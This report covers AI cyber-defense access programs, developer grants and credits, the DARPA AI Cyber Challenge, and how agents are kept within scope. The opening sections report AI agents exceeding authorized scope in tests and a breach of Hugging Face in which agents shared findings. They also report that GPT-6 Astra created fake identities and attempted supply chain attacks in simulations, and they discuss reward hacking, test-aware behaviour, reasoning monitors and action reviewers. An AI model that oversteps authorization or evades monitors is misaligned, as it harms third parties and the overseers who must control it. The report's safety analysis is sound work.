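The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a test in which agents had to break into three connected practice networks. The instructions identified the permitted networks and named several systems that were off limits. AISI gave the agents live internet access and disabled the models' cyber classifiers. OpenAI reports 19 events in which agents went beyond the permitted scope, two involving Sol and the rest involving another lab's models. Telling an agent its limits is therefore not always enough to keep it within them. The counts don't show which lab's models are safer, because one lab's models may have made many more attempts.

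OpenAI reported a large improvement with GPT-6 Astra, which never went beyond the authorized target in one of the company's tests, while Sol did so 48% of the time. But Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that OpenAI's launch announcement left out less flattering results from outside evaluators. In the evaluators' simulations, Astra created fake identities and attempted supply chain attacks, which reach victims by tampering with software they rely on. OpenAI included these findings in Astra's system card.

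Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI updated it to expand on the limits of its alignment tests. OpenAI now cautions that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. For example, a model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently.

### How often the Cyber models stay in scope

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Cyber网络安全模型* (2026) that GPT-5.6-Cyber stayed in scope in 94.49% of runs on OpenAI's ExploitGym Honeypot test. GPT-6 Cyber did so in 99.93% of runs, or 100% with safety instructions. The violation rate without those instructions fell almost 80-fold, from 5.51% to 0.07%. The real improvement may be smaller, because 凤凰网 also says that GPT-6 Cyber's training included a honeypot modeled on the Hugging Face incident. If that honeypot was similar to the test, the model may do worse in unfamiliar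 situations. But violations may be rarer in ordinary work, since the test is designed to elicit them.

The true failure rate could be above zero despite the 100% result. A measured rate of 0.07% implies at least about 1,300 runs, since one violation in fewer runs would give a higher figure. If OpenAI also did 1,300 runs with the safety instructions and saw no violations, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.2% (at 95% confidence).

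### What a small failure rate means at scale

Even a very low failure rate produces violations if customers run the model often enough. The table uses the rates OpenAI measured without the safety instructions and treats the runs as independent.

| Runs | GPT-5.6-Cyber: average violations | GPT-5.6-Cyber: chance of at least one | GPT-6 Cyber: average violations | GPT-6 Cyber: chance of at least one |
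|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 43% | 0.007 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 5.5 | 99.7% | 0.07 | 6.8% |
| 1,000 | 55 | Over 99.9% | 0.7 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 551 | Over 99.9% | 7 | 99.9% |

A small team that runs GPT-6 Cyber 100 times would probably see no violation, but OpenAI should expect some across all its customers.

These rates are per run, and an agent may take many actions in one run. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports about 17,600 recovered actions over roughly four and a half days in the Hugging Face campaign. If a run averages 100 actions, which is only a guess, a rate of 0.07% per run would be about 0.0007% per action, and 17,600 actions would have about a 12% chance of including at least one violation. To bring that chance down to 1%, the model could go out of scope only about once in 1.75 million actions.

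Real violations are also unlikely to be independent. At Hugging Face, agents shared what they found, so one agent's discovery helped many others exceed their authorization. Such clustering makes long periods without violations more likely than the table suggests, but it also makes any violation more likely to come with many others. Violations also vary in seriousness, from opening a forbidden page to taking over another company's servers.

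### Training agents to stop

In response to the incident, OpenAI has changed how it trains agents. Its graders increasingly check how an agent completed a task as well as whether it succeeded. An agent can now earn a reward for recognizing that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This addresses one of the main causes of the incident, which was that the agents almost never gave up on tasks that seemed impossible.

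OpenAI is also building training exercises in which agents must distrust unauthorized instructions or keep to their original permissions after finding a password or a new tool. These exercises target the kind of mistake made by the agent that accepted another agent's "GO." *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reported that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Cyber to be more cautious about user intent and less prone to reward hacking.

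Training alone can't settle every question of scope. A model may learn not to use a password it wasn't given, but on some penetration tests the client wants to know what an intruder could reach with a stolen password. The agent needs to know what the client has agreed to, so the tester has to state the scope clearly at the start.

### Reviewing actions before they run

In August OpenAI began moving Codex users from full-access mode to automatic review, according to The Next Web. Under automatic review, a separate AI system examines an agent's risky actions before they take effect, a check that full-access mode lacks.

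When OpenAI ran its reviewer on records from the Hugging Face incident, the reviewer flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI didn't say what share the reviewer missed or how often it would have interrupted legitimate work. False alarms matter a great deal to penetration testers, because an exploit looks dangerous even when the client has asked for it. A reviewer given the authorized scope could allow the exploit against the client's server and block it elsewhere.

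A reviewer can also catch some of the model's failures. If the reviewer independently stopped 90% of out-of-scope runs, the seven violations expected in 10,000 runs of GPT-6 Cyber would fall to fewer than one on average. But the reviewer could misjudge the same situations as the agent, so their failures may not be independent.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or a test. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved those monitors using lessons from the incident, so they might work less well on an unfamiliar one. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, which OpenAI's staff failed to do in June. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity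 if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### Stronger sandboxes

OpenAI is building more isolated sandboxes and has added controls meant to prevent a break-in on one system from giving access to the internet or other internal networks. It is also continuously testing these barriers by using its own models to attack them. In July the agents got out through the package service, which was inside the sandbox's boundary but had its own internet access. Any shared service that an agent can reach may create the same problem.

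Verified users can apply the same principle when they look for flaws in a copy of their own software, because the agent doesn't need the internet once it has the code and tools. A penetration test of a live system is harder to contain, since the agent has to reach real servers. Outbound network controls can still block addresses outside the authorized scope, but they wouldn't protect other customers who share a permitted server, or stop the agent from doing things there that the client had prohibited.

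## Grants, usage credits and partner schemes

Isolated test environments, monitoring and staff who can check an agent's findings cost money, and many organizations that most need better security have little to spend. AI developers have responded with usage credits, free scans, training and some donations. OpenAI's largest commitment is worth $1 billion and Anthropic's up to $100 million, though both consist mainly of access to the companies' own models.

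Credits alone don't loosen a model's safeguards, so a security testing firm with $50,000 in ordinary Claude credits could still have its exploit work blocked. A firm with Red Team Access faces looser safeguards but normally pays for its own use. A few schemes provide both credits and looser safeguards.

| Scheme | Amount and form | Recipients | Looser safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Cybersecurity Grant Program, 2026 round | $10 million in credits | Teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws | No |
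| OpenAI, open-source support, including Patch the Planet | $17 million in credits and direct support | Security firms and open-source maintainers | None announced |
| OpenAI, Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support | Essential services, local governments, small banks, nonprofits, maintainers | Yes, with Daybreak approval |
| Anthropic, Project Glasswing | Up to $100 million in credits | Glasswing members | Yes |
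| Anthropic, Glasswing donations | $4 million in donations | Open-source security organizations | No |
| Anthropic, Defender Advantage Fund | $35 million in credits | Organizations that help maintainers secure their software | No |
| Anthropic, OSS Scanner | Free scans, no published total | Open-source projects that opt in | No, maintainers receive only the results |
| Anthropic, Critical Infrastructure Defense Program | Models, engineers and threat research, no published total | A small first group | Not stated |

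### OpenAI's grants and credits

OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program began in 2023, before any of the verified-access programs. The $10 million that OpenAI committed in February 2026 goes through this program as API credits, which pay for using OpenAI's models from a customer's own software. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first four recipients in April. Socket and Semgrep work on software supply chain security, while Calif and Trail of Bits combine AI models with human vulnerability researchers.

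The requirement for a record of fixing flaws favors specialist firms over volunteers who maintain popular libraries but have never done security research. The same announcement lists Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and other large companies as supporters of Trusted Access for Cyber, but doesn't say they received credits.

OpenAI built Patch the Planet with Trail of Bits to help open-source projects more directly. Experts check what the models find, develop and test patches, and report the flaws privately, while the maintainers decide which patches to accept. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page lists 65 projects under review and 458 patches that maintainers have accepted. It also gives a figure of $17 million for open-source security, covering Trail of Bits, Calif, other recipients and the wider community of maintainers. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the $17 million is credits, or whether it includes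 any of the earlier $10 million.

OpenAI made the largest commitment on September 3, the day it released GPT-6 Astra. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), it promised $1 billion in support and aimed for recipients to use it within six months. Priority goes to water and electricity companies, state and local governments, community and regional banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. The program began in the United States, and OpenAI planned to extend it to partner countries within weeks. Organizations can register their interest, but registering doesn't guarantee support.

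OpenAI had already tried a small version of this after attacks on US water systems, when it offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, Daybreak access and technical help. Teams used the support to review code and system settings, develop patches and confirm that the fixes worked while the water systems kept running.

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* points out that the $1 billion is "credits, access and training rather than cash," so a water utility can't use it to hire an engineer or replace an old pump controller. A week earlier, OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* had asked AI companies to provide "significant funding" as well as model access, training and hands-on support. OpenAI's own program is strong on access, training and support but provides no cash.

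The $1 billion figure is also hard to interpret. OpenAI sets the price of its models, so providing that much use probably costs the company less. "Subsidized" could mean that some recipients still pay part of the price. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how much of the money recipients have used, although the six months are half over.

Recipients still need Daybreak approval before OpenAI relaxes the safeguards, and many small utilities would struggle to use the models without help. OpenAI is therefore running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports thousands of American public bodies, including schools, hospitals and utilities. The pilot gives a first group of public-sector and water-system defenders Daybreak access, guided training and hands-on help.

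Other organizations can benefit through OpenAI's partners. By September, security companies had announced more than 35 products and services that use Daybreak models. A hospital that buys one pays the security company and receives no usage credits.

### Anthropic's credits, donations and free scans

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it gave members access to Mythos Preview and committed up to $100 million in credits to pay for their use of it. Divided evenly among the roughly 50 original members, the full amount would have been about $2 million each. Members such as Amazon and JPMorganChase could easily have paid for their own use, so the credits probably mattered more to them as a reason to start quickly than as financial help.

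Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organizations. This is much less than the value of its Claude credits, but it is more flexible because organizations can spend it on salaries, not just on Claude.

Anthropic's $35 million Defender Advantage Fund, announced in August, also consists of credits, which go to organizations that help maintainers. It supports patching known flaws in widely used projects, automating scans and patches in ways that other projects can copy, and making software resistant to whole classes of attack. Anthropic started with a few large pilot grants to learn what works. It described the fund and the Cyber Verification Program separately, so a recipient that needs looser safeguards presumably has to apply to the program as well.

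In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner and the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program. Projects that opt in to OSS Scanner get free scans, and each finding comes with a demonstration of the flaw, an explanation and possible patches. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* that maintainers of large projects had asked for everything the model found in their software, even findings that no person had reviewed. OSS Scanner gives them reports sooner, but Anthropic warns that they may contain errors.

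Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program provides models, on-site engineers and research on attackers to people who protect operational technology, the equipment that runs power grids, water systems and transport networks. *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) described it as a move beyond giving defenders access to models. Anthropic is working with eleven companies, including Dragos and Nozomi Networks, which specialize in industrial security, and Rockwell Automation, which makes industrial control equipment.

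Anthropic says it has already offered models and technical support to more than half of the US states and to large infrastructure operators. Some of that work included red teaming, which Anthropic's public models would often block, so at least some participants probably have access to models with looser safeguards.

### OpenAI's work with NATO

OpenAI's partnership with NATO is mainly about access, and neither side seems to have published what NATO pays, if anything. In March 2026, OpenAI was considering a deal to put its AI on NATO's unclassified networks, according to Techzine's *After Pentagon deal, OpenAI sets its sights on NATO*. The work OpenAI announced in November is narrower and concerns cyber defense.

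The NATO Communications and Information Agency, which runs much of the alliance's technology, gives NATO's core institutions access to OpenAI's models through Daybreak. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* says the purpose is to help protect allied networks. It describes Daybreak's uses as reviewing software, investigating suspicious activity, confirming vulnerabilities, and developing and testing fixes. The headline of Tucker (2026), *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*, suggests that NATO has OpenAI's strongest security model, but OpenAI refers only to "advanced cybersecurity models" and doesn't name an access tier.

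NATO's cyber specialists have also used Daybreak in training. From November 2 to 6, the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence held its Crossed Swords exercise in Tallinn, according to Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026). Participants built, used and evaluated AI agents for cyber operations, and the training emphasized human oversight.

NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens in a month. EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026) notes that OpenAI didn't specify the period the figure covers, and "up to" suggests that it describes the busiest month. The figure counts "raw" tokens, which probably include text that an agent rereads at every step. If an agent takes 100 steps to examine a program and rereads 100,000 tokens of code and notes each time, the job uses 10 million tokens, so 300 billion tokens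 would cover about 30,000 such jobs.

That is heavy use, but it doesn't show how much safer NATO's networks have become. OpenAI's examples of repaired flaws come from two other agencies with access to its models, the EU's ENISA and Poland's CERT Polska. NATO may have good reasons to keep its own findings secret.

Using 300 billion tokens could be expensive, at $300,000 for every dollar in the average price per million tokens. Zorz (2026), in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*, reported that Dylan Browne, the head of the NATO agency, said experience with the models would help it control costs, compare competing products and decide what to buy. NATO has at least one alternative, since it reportedly received access to Anthropic's Mythos in June. It also has more to spend. DiMolfetta and Konkel (2026), in *NATO cyberdefense spending rises tenfold as AI threats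 grow, official says*, reported in December that an official said NATO's cyberdefense spending had risen tenfold.

OpenAI has made similar arrangements with national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. In September it opened Daybreak to Ukraine to help defend civilian infrastructure. Ukraine's national response team handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025, according to *'Ukraine is already on the front line'* (Stan, 2026).

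### Who pays for checking and fixing flaws

The main objection to paying for AI use is that, as Anthropic acknowledged in June, finding flaws is no longer the slow part of security work. In open-source projects, an unpaid volunteer often has to check each finding, choose a safe fix and release an update.

If a volunteer has four hours a week for a project, and a free scan reports 20 flaws that each take two hours to check and fix, the scan has created ten weeks of work. A good demonstration of each flaw and a suggested patch might halve that time, but the work would still take five weeks, and the next scan might arrive before then.

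Anthropic's experience supports the objection. By October, its models had flagged more than 29,000 possible flaws in open-source software, but people had reviewed only about 6,000, according to Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). By November 2, Anthropic knew of patches for only 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had reported to maintainers (Anthropic, 2026).

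Anthropic says that maintainers used to receive mostly "slop" from language models and now receive high-quality bug reports. Better reports take less time to check, but a maintainer who receives many more of them can still have more work.

Patch the Planet deals with the problem most directly, because its experts check findings and prepare patches before maintainers see them. According to *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic also works with outside security firms that check Claude's findings and notify maintainers. These arrangements save volunteer maintainers time, but they still have to review the patches and look after the code afterward.

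OSS Scanner saves maintainers less time because Anthropic skips some of the human review. Reports arrive sooner, but the project has to do more of the checking. Because the scheme is opt-in, this is reasonable for projects with enough staff, and some of them asked for it. A project with one overworked maintainer might be better off waiting for reviewed reports.

Donations and grants are the easiest way to pay for people. Besides Anthropic's $4 million, the Linux Foundation (2026) in March announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others. Two groups that specialize in open-source security, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, manage the money.

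GitHub pays projects directly through a separate program. According to GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security*, each project gets $10,000, with $6,000 paid during security training and $2,000 at each of the six-month and one-year check-ins. Projects are paid for taking part and don't have to fix a certain number of flaws. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, $10,000 would buy 100 hours of work, or about two hours a week for a year.

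Usage credits account for most of the sums that OpenAI and Anthropic have announced. Maintainers can use them for repair work, such as having a model remove duplicate reports, test whether a flaw is real or draft a patch, and the Defender Advantage Fund supports this kind of automation. But credits can't pay volunteers for the time they spend reviewing the results.

### How credits bring in customers

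Credits also help the companies that give them away. Recipients can spend them only on the issuing company's models, and over several months they may build its tools into their daily work and train staff to use them. When the credits run out, they have to pay, switch to a competitor or stop. OpenAI wants defenders to use its $1 billion within six months, so many utilities and local governments could face that choice in early 2027.

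ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* argues that Glasswing ties major institutions to Anthropic's models and tools, and connects the program with the company's plans to go public. Glasswing's largest members may be less tied to Anthropic than the article suggests. Google, for example, has its own security models, and a big bank can afford to test several developers' products. A small utility with no security staff would find it much harder to switch.

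The help has value despite the commercial motive. A flaw that a utility fixes with free credits stays fixed after the credits expire, whichever model the utility uses next. But the utility will have new flaws to find and fix, and by then it may have to pay OpenAI's normal prices.

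## Frontier models in the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge

AI companies were giving security teams credits well before the verified-access programs of 2026. From 2023 to 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build systems that find and fix flaws in open-source software without human help. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran the contest with ARPA-H, a US agency for health research.

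The contest was an early example of subsidized access but probably not of verified access. Teams got free use of commercial models, technical support and higher rate limits from Anthropic. DARPA's rules for the final don't mention looser cyber safeguards, though a private arrangement is possible.

### What the AI companies supplied

The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Launches Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge to Protect America's Critical Software* (2023) named the four companies as partners at the launch. DARPA's main results page, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for the final, or $50,000 for each of the seven finalists.

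| Stage | Language models | Cloud computing |
|---|---|---|
| Semifinal, 2024 | $5,000 per team from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | $5,000 per team from Microsoft |
| Development for the final | $50,000 per team from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | $100,000 per team |
| Scored final, 2025 | Limit of $50,000 per team across all approved models | Limit of $85,000 per team |

DARPA credits Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with "technical support", and Microsoft and the Open Source Security Foundation with expert advice. It doesn't say how many engineers the companies assigned.

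DARPA did some vetting of the teams. Under its *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024), a team needed at least one US citizen or permanent resident, a paper describing its technical approach, and leaders who were not under US sanctions. These checks determined who could compete, but the rules do not tie them to which tasks a model would perform.

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) allowed teams in the final to use commercial models that the organizers had approved, at public list prices and under each provider's rate limits and terms of service. These were mostly the same terms any paying customer would get, but the organizers supplied the API keys and required teams to log their use of the models.

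The clearest exception was the rate limits. Kim, Han and colleagues, who built the winning system, report in *ATLANTIS* (2025) that Anthropic's standard limits were too low for a system working on many programs at once. The organizers negotiated an increase of more than fourfold. Claude Sonnet 4's limit, for example, rose from the standard 200,000 input tokens a minute to 1.5 million.

### Whether refusals got in the way

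Model refusals don't seem to have been a major problem in the competition. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied all seven finalists' code, the competition records and the teams' own accounts. They describe many reasons why systems failed, from full disks to faulty settings, but don't mention refusals. Several of these researchers competed in the final and others helped run the contest, so they had unusually good information but also some interest in how the contest looked.

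Models may have refused less security work in mid-2025. *BountyBench* (2025), a benchmark from that May, tested AI agents on writing scripts that exploit real flaws. OpenAI's Codex CLI refused more often than the other agents, and the researchers attribute this to its built-in instructions. The others rarely refused, perhaps because the prompt described them as cybersecurity experts working for an ethical purpose. If the public models already did most of what the contest required, the companies had little reason to loosen their safeguards.

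### How the final worked

The scored round began on June 26, 2025, and lasted about 143 hours. DARPA cut off the teams' access to their own cloud accounts when the round began, so nobody could repair a system that broke down.

The round had 48 scored challenges based on 24 open-source projects written in C or Java, including the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyzer Wireshark. The organizers planted 63 flaws. They wrote most of these by hand, modeling them on past flaws, so that the answers wouldn't be in the language models' training data.

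In 16 challenges, a system had 12 hours to search a whole codebase. In the other 32, it had six hours to check whether a recent change had introduced a flaw. Up to eight challenges could run at once.

To prove a flaw, a system had to submit an input that made the software crash or otherwise fail. The input was passed through a harness, a small test program that feeds data to one part of the software. A proof earned up to two points and a patch up to six. Systems also earned up to one point for correctly judging whether a bug report was true. The points available for each task fell over time, to half by the deadline.

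A system that linked a proof to the right patch earned a bonus of half their combined value. A proof and patch submitted immediately and linked correctly were therefore worth 12 points (2 + 6 + 4), and the same work submitted at the deadline was worth six. Linking both to a valid bug report from the organizers added three more points.

DARPA then multiplied the score for each challenge by 1 − (1 − r)^4, where r is the share of submissions that were correct. A system that was wrong half the time kept about 94% of its points, but one that was wrong 80% of the time kept only 59%.

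A patch had to stop every known crash caused by the flaw, including those other teams had found, and the software still had to pass its functional tests. People reviewed the patches after the round.

### Flaws found and patched

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). DARPA first reported 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number, so older accounts give 77% and 61%. In the 2024 semifinal, the teams found 37% and patched 25%. Better models may explain some of the improvement, but the finalists also had another year to work and much larger budgets.

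The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 across 10 projects, with patches for 12. Maintainers had independently found and fixed at least one of them.

| Team | Score | Flaws found | Correct patches | Spent on models | Spent on cloud computing | Prize in the final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
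| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 84% | $29,400 | $73,900 | $4 million |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 79% | $21,100 | $18,500 | $3 million |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 32% | $11,500 | $20,300 | $1.5 million |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 23% | $12,200 | $63,200 | – |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 100% | $2,900 | $54,900 | – |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 75% | $1,100 | $38,700 | – |
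| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 33% | $600 | $7,100 | – |

Each finalist had already won $2 million in the semifinal. Theori lost about 16 points for inaccurate submissions and finished less than nine points behind Trail of Bits, a gap that cost Theori $1.5 million in prize money.

The scores are a poor measure of the models' ability because several systems broke down. Wireshark alone needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crashed some systems. Lacrosse's main scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its submission software. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system reliably applying basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

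### What a success cost

DARPA's best-known figure is an average cost of about $152 per successful task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts a proof, a patch, a judgment on a bug report and a set of linked submissions each as a success, so the figure is not the cost of finding and fixing a flaw.

The teams spent $359,000 in total. At DARPA's average of $152 per success, that implies about 2,400 successes, but Zhang and colleagues count only 590 submissions after removing duplicates, and some of those were wrong. DARPA's average therefore probably includes many duplicates.

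Team Atlanta spent about $2,400 per flaw found, and Theori spent $940. These figures include patching and judging bug reports, but not salaries or the credits used during development. They are still low compared with the cost of a skilled researcher's time, though the existing harnesses reduced the work required.

### How the winning system divided the work

Team Atlanta brought together researchers from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and the South Korean universities KAIST and POSTECH. Its system, Atlantis, combined language models with fuzzing, an older technique that runs a program on huge numbers of random or altered inputs to find crashes.

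Fuzzing is fast, but it struggles when a program rejects input that isn't in the right format. Suppose a flaw lies in code that reads a formula inside a spreadsheet. Random data almost never forms a valid spreadsheet, so the fuzzer won't reach that code. A language model can read the source code, work out the format and write a short script that produces valid spreadsheets. The fuzzer then alters those files thousands of times and keeps the versions that reach new parts of the program.

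Atlantis also used conventional tools to calculate which inputs would send a program down a particular path. When an input caused a crash, ordinary software ran it again to confirm the result and discarded duplicates. Atlantis ran its patching agents only after these steps. It had eight, with different designs, and stopped when one produced a patch that passed the automatic tests.

The module that used language models most produced 84 of Atlantis's 118 confirmed proofs, or 71%, according to the team's incomplete logs. It also ran fuzzers, so the figure doesn't isolate the models' contribution.

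Zhang and colleagues got a better estimate by running ordinary fuzzing, without language models, on the planted flaws. It found 34 of the 63. It caught 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only four of the 23 in Java, where inputs tend to need more structure. Six of the finalists each found seven to 16 flaws that this fuzzing had missed, and the researchers attribute this mainly to language models.

The result for 42-b3yond-6ug supports the same conclusion. The team relied mostly on fuzzing, spent $1,100 on models and found 41 flaws, two fewer than the winner. Language models helped conventional tools find more flaws, but those tools were already finding many.

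Models were more essential for patching, and their mistakes there were harder to detect. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Code write patches for the planted flaws. Experts read the 53 patches that passed every automatic check and found that 20 were wrong. Some stopped the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the program did. One patch for an image library made it produce the wrong colors at the edges. The two highest-scoring teams did better, but 16% to 21% of their patches were incorrect.

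### Which models the teams chose

About 94% of the finalists' spending on models went to Anthropic and OpenAI, including roughly 70% to Anthropic alone. No team used its full allowance, so the budget didn't limit how much the teams ran the models.

Team Atlanta favored OpenAI's o4-mini, GPT-4o and o3, while Trail of Bits used cheaper models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 mini and broke the work into smaller steps. Kim and colleagues suggest that stronger models helped Team Atlanta win, but the effect of the models is hard to separate from that of the team's larger computing budget and a system that kept running.

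Trail of Bits (2025) emphasized efficiency, reporting that the team spent $181 per point, compared with about $263 for Team Atlanta, though Theori spent about $151.

DARPA banned custom models in the semifinal but allowed them in the final if the organizers could reproduce them. Two teams trained versions of open models, but only Team Atlanta used one in the final. It was a small Llama model that helped the team's patching agents find relevant code. Commercial models were a safer choice for most teams because training their own would have been slow and expensive and might not have improved their scores.

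### What became of the systems

DARPA required all seven finalists to release their systems as open-source software. Four did so on August 8, 2025, the day DARPA published the results, and the other three did so later. DARPA and ARPA-H also offered the teams another $1.4 million to integrate their technology into software used in critical infrastructure.

The released code was still hard to use because the teams had designed their systems for large clusters on Microsoft's cloud, with hundreds of dollars to spend on each challenge. A volunteer who maintains a small library usually has one computer and no budget for language models. Zhang and colleagues identify this as a barrier to adoption but don't say how many projects use the systems.

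Researchers at Georgia Tech have since started OSS-CRS to make the systems easier to run and combine on ordinary open-source projects. *PatchIsland* (2026) continues Team Atlanta's patching work by coordinating several AI agents to repair flaws as a fuzzer finds them. Trail of Bits later built Patch the Planet with OpenAI.

Zhang and colleagues expect stronger models to allow simpler systems, and cite Claude Mythos Preview as an example of recent progress. They still see a role for fuzzers and other conventional tools, because a model may report a flaw that doesn't exist, while a crash produced by a fuzzer shows that something is wrong.

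### How the task differs from attacking live systems

In the AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA asked competing systems to trigger crashes rather than build working attacks. Each system worked separately on copies of real software, and repairs earned the most points. In DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, systems exploited flaws in one another's software on a simplified operating system.

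As in CyberGym, a crash proves that a flaw exists but doesn't give an attacker control. Someone attacking a live server would also need to reach the flaw from outside, perhaps without the source code, and avoid detection. The contest's systems had the source code and a harness that delivered their input directly to the part under test. They also had almost no internet access, so they couldn't enter someone else's network.

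At Anthropic today, most of the work in the contest would need no more than Defense Access, and some would need no approval. The contest is therefore good evidence that commercial models can help with defensive work, but it provides very little evidence about what defenders gain from the exploit development that higher tiers allow.

The released systems could still help attackers, because an input that crashes a program gives them a starting point for an exploit. Zhang and colleagues warn that someone could adapt the systems to generate exploits automatically. That person would also need a model that will write exploits.

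## Uptake of the programs and what their users have found and fixed

DARPA could score its contest accurately because the organizers had planted most of the flaws and people reviewed the patches. Members of verified-access programs search software with an unknown number of flaws, and few publish what they find. Most of the published figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which benefit from high numbers.

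### How many have joined

No developer seems to have published how many users it has approved in total or how many of them use their access. The available figures measure different things.

| Date in 2026 | Program | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic, Project Glasswing | 11 named partners and more than 40 other organizations | Organizations with access |
| April 14 | OpenAI, Trusted Access for Cyber | Thousands of individuals, hundreds of teams | A plan |
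| June 2 | Anthropic, Project Glasswing | About 150 more organizations | Organizations that Anthropic had chosen but that still had to meet its security requirements |
| June | OpenAI, full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber | About 30 | Partners who could use the model at first |
| September 2 | Google, Fairwind | More than 650 | Partners, some of whom may not have the security model |
| Early December | Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program | No figure | – |
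| Early December | OpenAI, Daybreak Blue and Red | No figure | – |

Glasswing's first group is the only one in the table known to have been active. Anthropic reported in June that every member had begun using Mythos Preview on a large scale within the first weeks. Anthropic doesn't seem to have said how many of the 150 organizations it added that month later received the model.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have said whether it reached the thousands of individuals it planned for in April. CyberMaterial's figure of about 30 partners in June covers only the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program. Many other approved users had access to less permissive models, so the figure is a poor guide to OpenAI's total membership.

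SQ Magazine reported in June that Codex Security had scanned more than 30 million commits, or saved sets of changes, in over 30,000 codebases. These figures can't be used to estimate program membership, because a single company may own hundreds of codebases and the figures don't show how many of the tool's users had passed an identity check.

The security companies Cycode, Escape and Reclaim Security have all announced that they were accepted into Anthropic's program. *Secure.com Joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program* (2026) came with a report that the company calls the first public map of how the industry uses this access. Such a map will probably overstate security vendors' share of the membership, because a bank's internal security team has little reason to advertise that it joined.

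### What applicants and members report

Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish typical waiting times or rejection rates. The slow reviews for Red Team Access and the complaints from OpenAI users who lost Daybreak Blue in August don't show how common such problems are.

Accepted companies mostly describe what they hope to do with the access. Escape builds tools that attack its customers' software to find weaknesses, and its chief technology officer, Antoine Carossio, welcomed the access as a way to study how a real attacker would reason. Reclaim Security promised to share more as the program develops. Announcing an acceptance is also good publicity for a security vendor, so these announcements are weak evidence that the access is useful.

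The protest in June is better evidence that defenders wanted the models. After a US government order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organized the letter and told Axios that the government had set a precedent that "American models can't do defensive security research". Signatories didn't have to be members of Glasswing, and Fable 5 had been open to the public, so the letter isn't a direct measure of support for verified access.

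Safeguards still block some of the work of approved users. In one of OpenAI's tests, models had to exploit flaws in GitLab, PostgreSQL and Jenkins, three widely used server programs. GPT-6 Astra with Daybreak Blue refused every task, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95%, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026). A team that needs working exploits for server software may therefore get little from Daybreak Blue, the lower tier.

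Some criticism of Anthropic's program is harsher, but there is little public evidence for it. PulseAugur's *Researcher finds Anthropic's AI cyber verification program flawed*, a summary written by a language model, reports that a security researcher considers the program fundamentally broken. The summary names no specific fault and wrongly describes the program as a check on the safety of Anthropic's own models.

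### From a suspected flaw to an installed patch

Companies use "found" both for candidates, which are possible flaws that a model has flagged, and for flaws that someone has confirmed.

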